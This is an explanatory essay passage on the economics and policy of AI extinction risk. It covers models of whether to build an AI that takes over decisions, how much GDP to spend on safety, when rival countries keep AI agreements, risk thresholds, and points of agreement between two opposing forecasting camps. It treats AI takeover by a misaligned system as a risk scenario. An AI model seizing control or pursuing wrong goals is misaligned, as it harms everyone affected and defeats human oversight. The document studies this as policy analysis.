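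*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers a single gamble instead of a yearly risk. In its model, AI takes over the world's important decisions and makes the economy grow by as much as 30% a year, compared with 1.75% otherwise. But the AI may have the wrong goals, in which case everyone dies immediately. A benevolent planner decides on humanity's behalf whether to build it.

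With a risk aversion of 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, and a 3% yearly discount on future well-being, the planner should build the AI only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. With a risk aversion of 1, the limit is about 45%. Both limits refer to the chance of extinction given an AI takeover, so they are not directly comparable with most p(doom) figures. If the chance of a takeover were 25%, a 0.28% risk of extinction afterward would add 0.07 percentage points to the overall probability of extinction.

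Very few published estimates meet the stricter limit. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 is above it, and their risk conditional on a takeover would presumably be higher. Under the looser limit, the baseline matters a great deal. Geoffrey Irving's 50% and the 40% implied by Yoshua Bengio's estimates would fall on opposite sides of the limit, although the two men hardly disagree. The events their estimates are conditional on are also not quite the same as a takeover.

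The stricter limit depends heavily on how good the model assumes life already is. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this already gives them 99.5% of the well-being that consumption could ever provide, so even very rapid growth could add almost nothing. If people consumed 100 times the minimum instead, the same equations would give a limit of about 6%.

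The limits of 0.28%, 6% and 45% come from different assumptions about the value of growth, with the probability of catastrophe unchanged. Growiec and Prettner point out that the decision may fall to a few political leaders or executives who are unusually willing to take risks. Dario Amodei, who gives a 25% chance that things will go very badly, could coherently continue to build AI if his risk aversion were 1, but a more risk-averse person with the same estimate would want him to stop.

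### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Whether or not a society accepts these gambles, it can spend money to improve its odds. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States effectively gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts consider the risk from AI over the next decade at least as large.

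American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. From this, Jones calculates that if the risk is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how much it reduces the risk. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even when he gives no weight to future generations. An article from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion and reports that in some scenarios the best amount to spend is more than 20% of GDP.

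One percent of GDP is roughly $900 a year for each American, or $18,000 over 20 years. Under the rule from earlier, at $10 million a life, that is worth paying if it lowers each person's risk of dying by at least 0.18 percentage points. The spending would have to remove about one fiftieth of the risk if the baseline is 10%, or about a fifth if it is 1%. At LeCun's estimate of 0.01%, the spending would not be worthwhile, because even removing the risk entirely would be worth only $1,000 per person.

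Growiec and Prettner reach much larger figures. Even at a risk aversion of 1, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Because the economy is growing by 30% a year, people would still be consuming as much as they do today after about seven years, and they would continue to get richer. The figure therefore can't be compared directly with the share of today's income that goes to AI safety, though present spending appears far too low under both models.

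Growiec and Prettner also claim that the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption to avoid risks as low as LeCun's. Their calculation uses a total risk of about 2% after an AI takeover. But LeCun's overall probability was under 0.01%, and their own breakdown of it assumes that a takeover is very unlikely, so it does not follow that someone with his overall estimate should give up 10% of consumption.

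### When countries would keep an agreement

A country that limits its AI development must worry that a rival will secretly continue its own. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) of a report on hardware that could verify how countries use AI chips uses a simple model to show when two powers would keep an agreement to limit AI. Each side values cooperation at 1, winning an AI race at 1.5, and losing the race at 0. A catastrophe that harms both sides also counts as 0.

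If an unrestrained race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, a country that breaks the agreement has an expected payoff of 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 times its probability of winning given no catastrophe. Cheating is worthwhile only if this payoff exceeds 1, which requires a probability of winning above 74%. Aarne and Petrie think the agreement could hold because the other side would join the race as soon as it discovered the cheating. If it discovered the cheating quickly, the cheater's chance of winning might be close to 50%.

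Two governments that put the danger of a race at 10% and 70% should thus both keep the agreement, as long as neither could gain a large lead by cheating. A higher estimate makes cheating less attractive, and if the estimate is above 33%, even certain victory is not worth the risk. (Aarne and Petrie give the formula for this limit as 1/U(W), where U(W) is the value of winning. That would be 67%, but their own inequality gives 1 − 1/U(W).)

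The baseline chance of catastrophe matters more to a country that is already far ahead. If it has an 80% chance of winning, it should join the agreement only if it puts the chance of catastrophe above about 17%. It would accept if its estimate were 20%, but at 10% it would refuse unless its rival offered concessions that made cooperation more valuable.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their model's weakest assumption is that governments consider defeat by a rival as bad as extinction. With defeat valued at 0 and a 10% risk, a country would keep the agreement if its chance of winning were no higher than 74%. If it valued defeat at 0.5, that limit would fall to 61%. The 10% is also uncertain. Aarne and Petrie start from the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers and raise it because they think the 5% already allows for international coordination. That is plausible, but the survey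 did not ask respondents what they assumed about coordination.

### Setting a maximum acceptable risk

Instead of comparing the costs and benefits of each measure, a government could set a maximum acceptable risk and refuse to let anyone build a system that exceeds it. The economic models provide possible values, though none is an official standard:

| Decision | Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk |
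|---|---|---|
| Start using a dangerous AI (Jones) | 10% growth | About 1.7% a year |
| Stop using it (Jones) | 1% yearly risk, risk aversion of 1 | 33% in total |
| Stop using it (Jones) | 1% yearly risk, risk aversion of 2 | 4% in total |
| Build an AI that will take over (Growiec and Prettner) | 30% growth, risk aversion of 1 | About 45%, once |
| Build an AI that will take over (Growiec and Prettner) | 30% growth, risk aversion of 1.5 | 0.28%, once |

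A strict limit on risk can make disagreement about the baseline risk irrelevant to a decision. If the limit were 0.28%, people who put the risk from the same system at 1% and 70% would both refuse permission to build it. The reader who thought that 2% and 17% called for similar policies seems to have had such a limit in mind. Reaching a risk of 0.01% would mean making AI 200 times safer if the risk is now 2%, or 1,700 times safer if it is 17%, and either would require drastic changes.

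Even with a looser limit of 20%, people who estimate the risk at 10% and 70% would still have to decide whose estimate to use. Developers would also have an incentive to choose assessors who give low estimates. Any limit must specify the outcome, the period and the condition as precisely as the estimates it applies to. Otherwise, a developer could meet a limit of 1% a year and still expose people to a risk of about 10% over a decade.

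### What two opposing camps agreed on

In 2025, two groups with very different expectations of AI tested whether people can agree on policy without agreeing about the future. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, expect AI to transform the world within about a decade. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, expect its effects to spread gradually, as those of electricity and the internet did. Kokotajlo's p(doom) is about 70%, while Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures are too unreliable to guide policy.

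At a workshop in July 2025, however, Kapoor, Larsen and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought the two camps together to write *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk Magazine published that November.

Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues list 11 points of agreement, about half of them on policy. They agree that alignment is unsolved, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also agree that current systems should not have autonomous control over nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions. They say developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should examine models during and after training, and whistleblowers should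 have stronger protection. They also want governments to employ people who understand the technology and to watch for any company secretly using AI to improve its own AI rapidly.

These measures are relatively cheap, and most would be useful even if the risk of extinction were negligible. For example, auditors could find ordinary security flaws, and officials who understand AI could regulate fraud better. If a measure's other benefits exceed its cost, its break-even baseline is zero, and people can support it whatever their p(doom). *Big bang, low bar* similarly recommends addressing short-term and long-term risks together.

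The agreement also rests on similar expectations for the next few years. Both camps thought that AI able to do virtually everything people can would probably not arrive before 2029, and that AI would remain a fairly normal technology until then. The *AI 2027* authors' median dates for such AI were between 2030 and 2035, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The ban on giving AI control of critical systems gives up few benefits while AI is unreliable, but it could give up large ones if AI came to outperform people.

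They still disagree widely about the longer term. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* calls the disagreement "paradigmatic", because the project expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and then to overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. Both camps consider alignment unsolved, but they differ on how much depends on solving it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that other ways of controlling AI will help manage its effects, while the *AI 2027* authors expect those methods to fail as systems become superhuman.

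Five willing authors are a small sample, and signing an essay is a much lighter commitment for them than passing a law would be for a government. Still, their list fits the decision rule well, because it contains measures that make sense at almost any baseline and leaves out those that would require large sacrifices, including Kokotajlo's proposal to delay superintelligence until about 2040.
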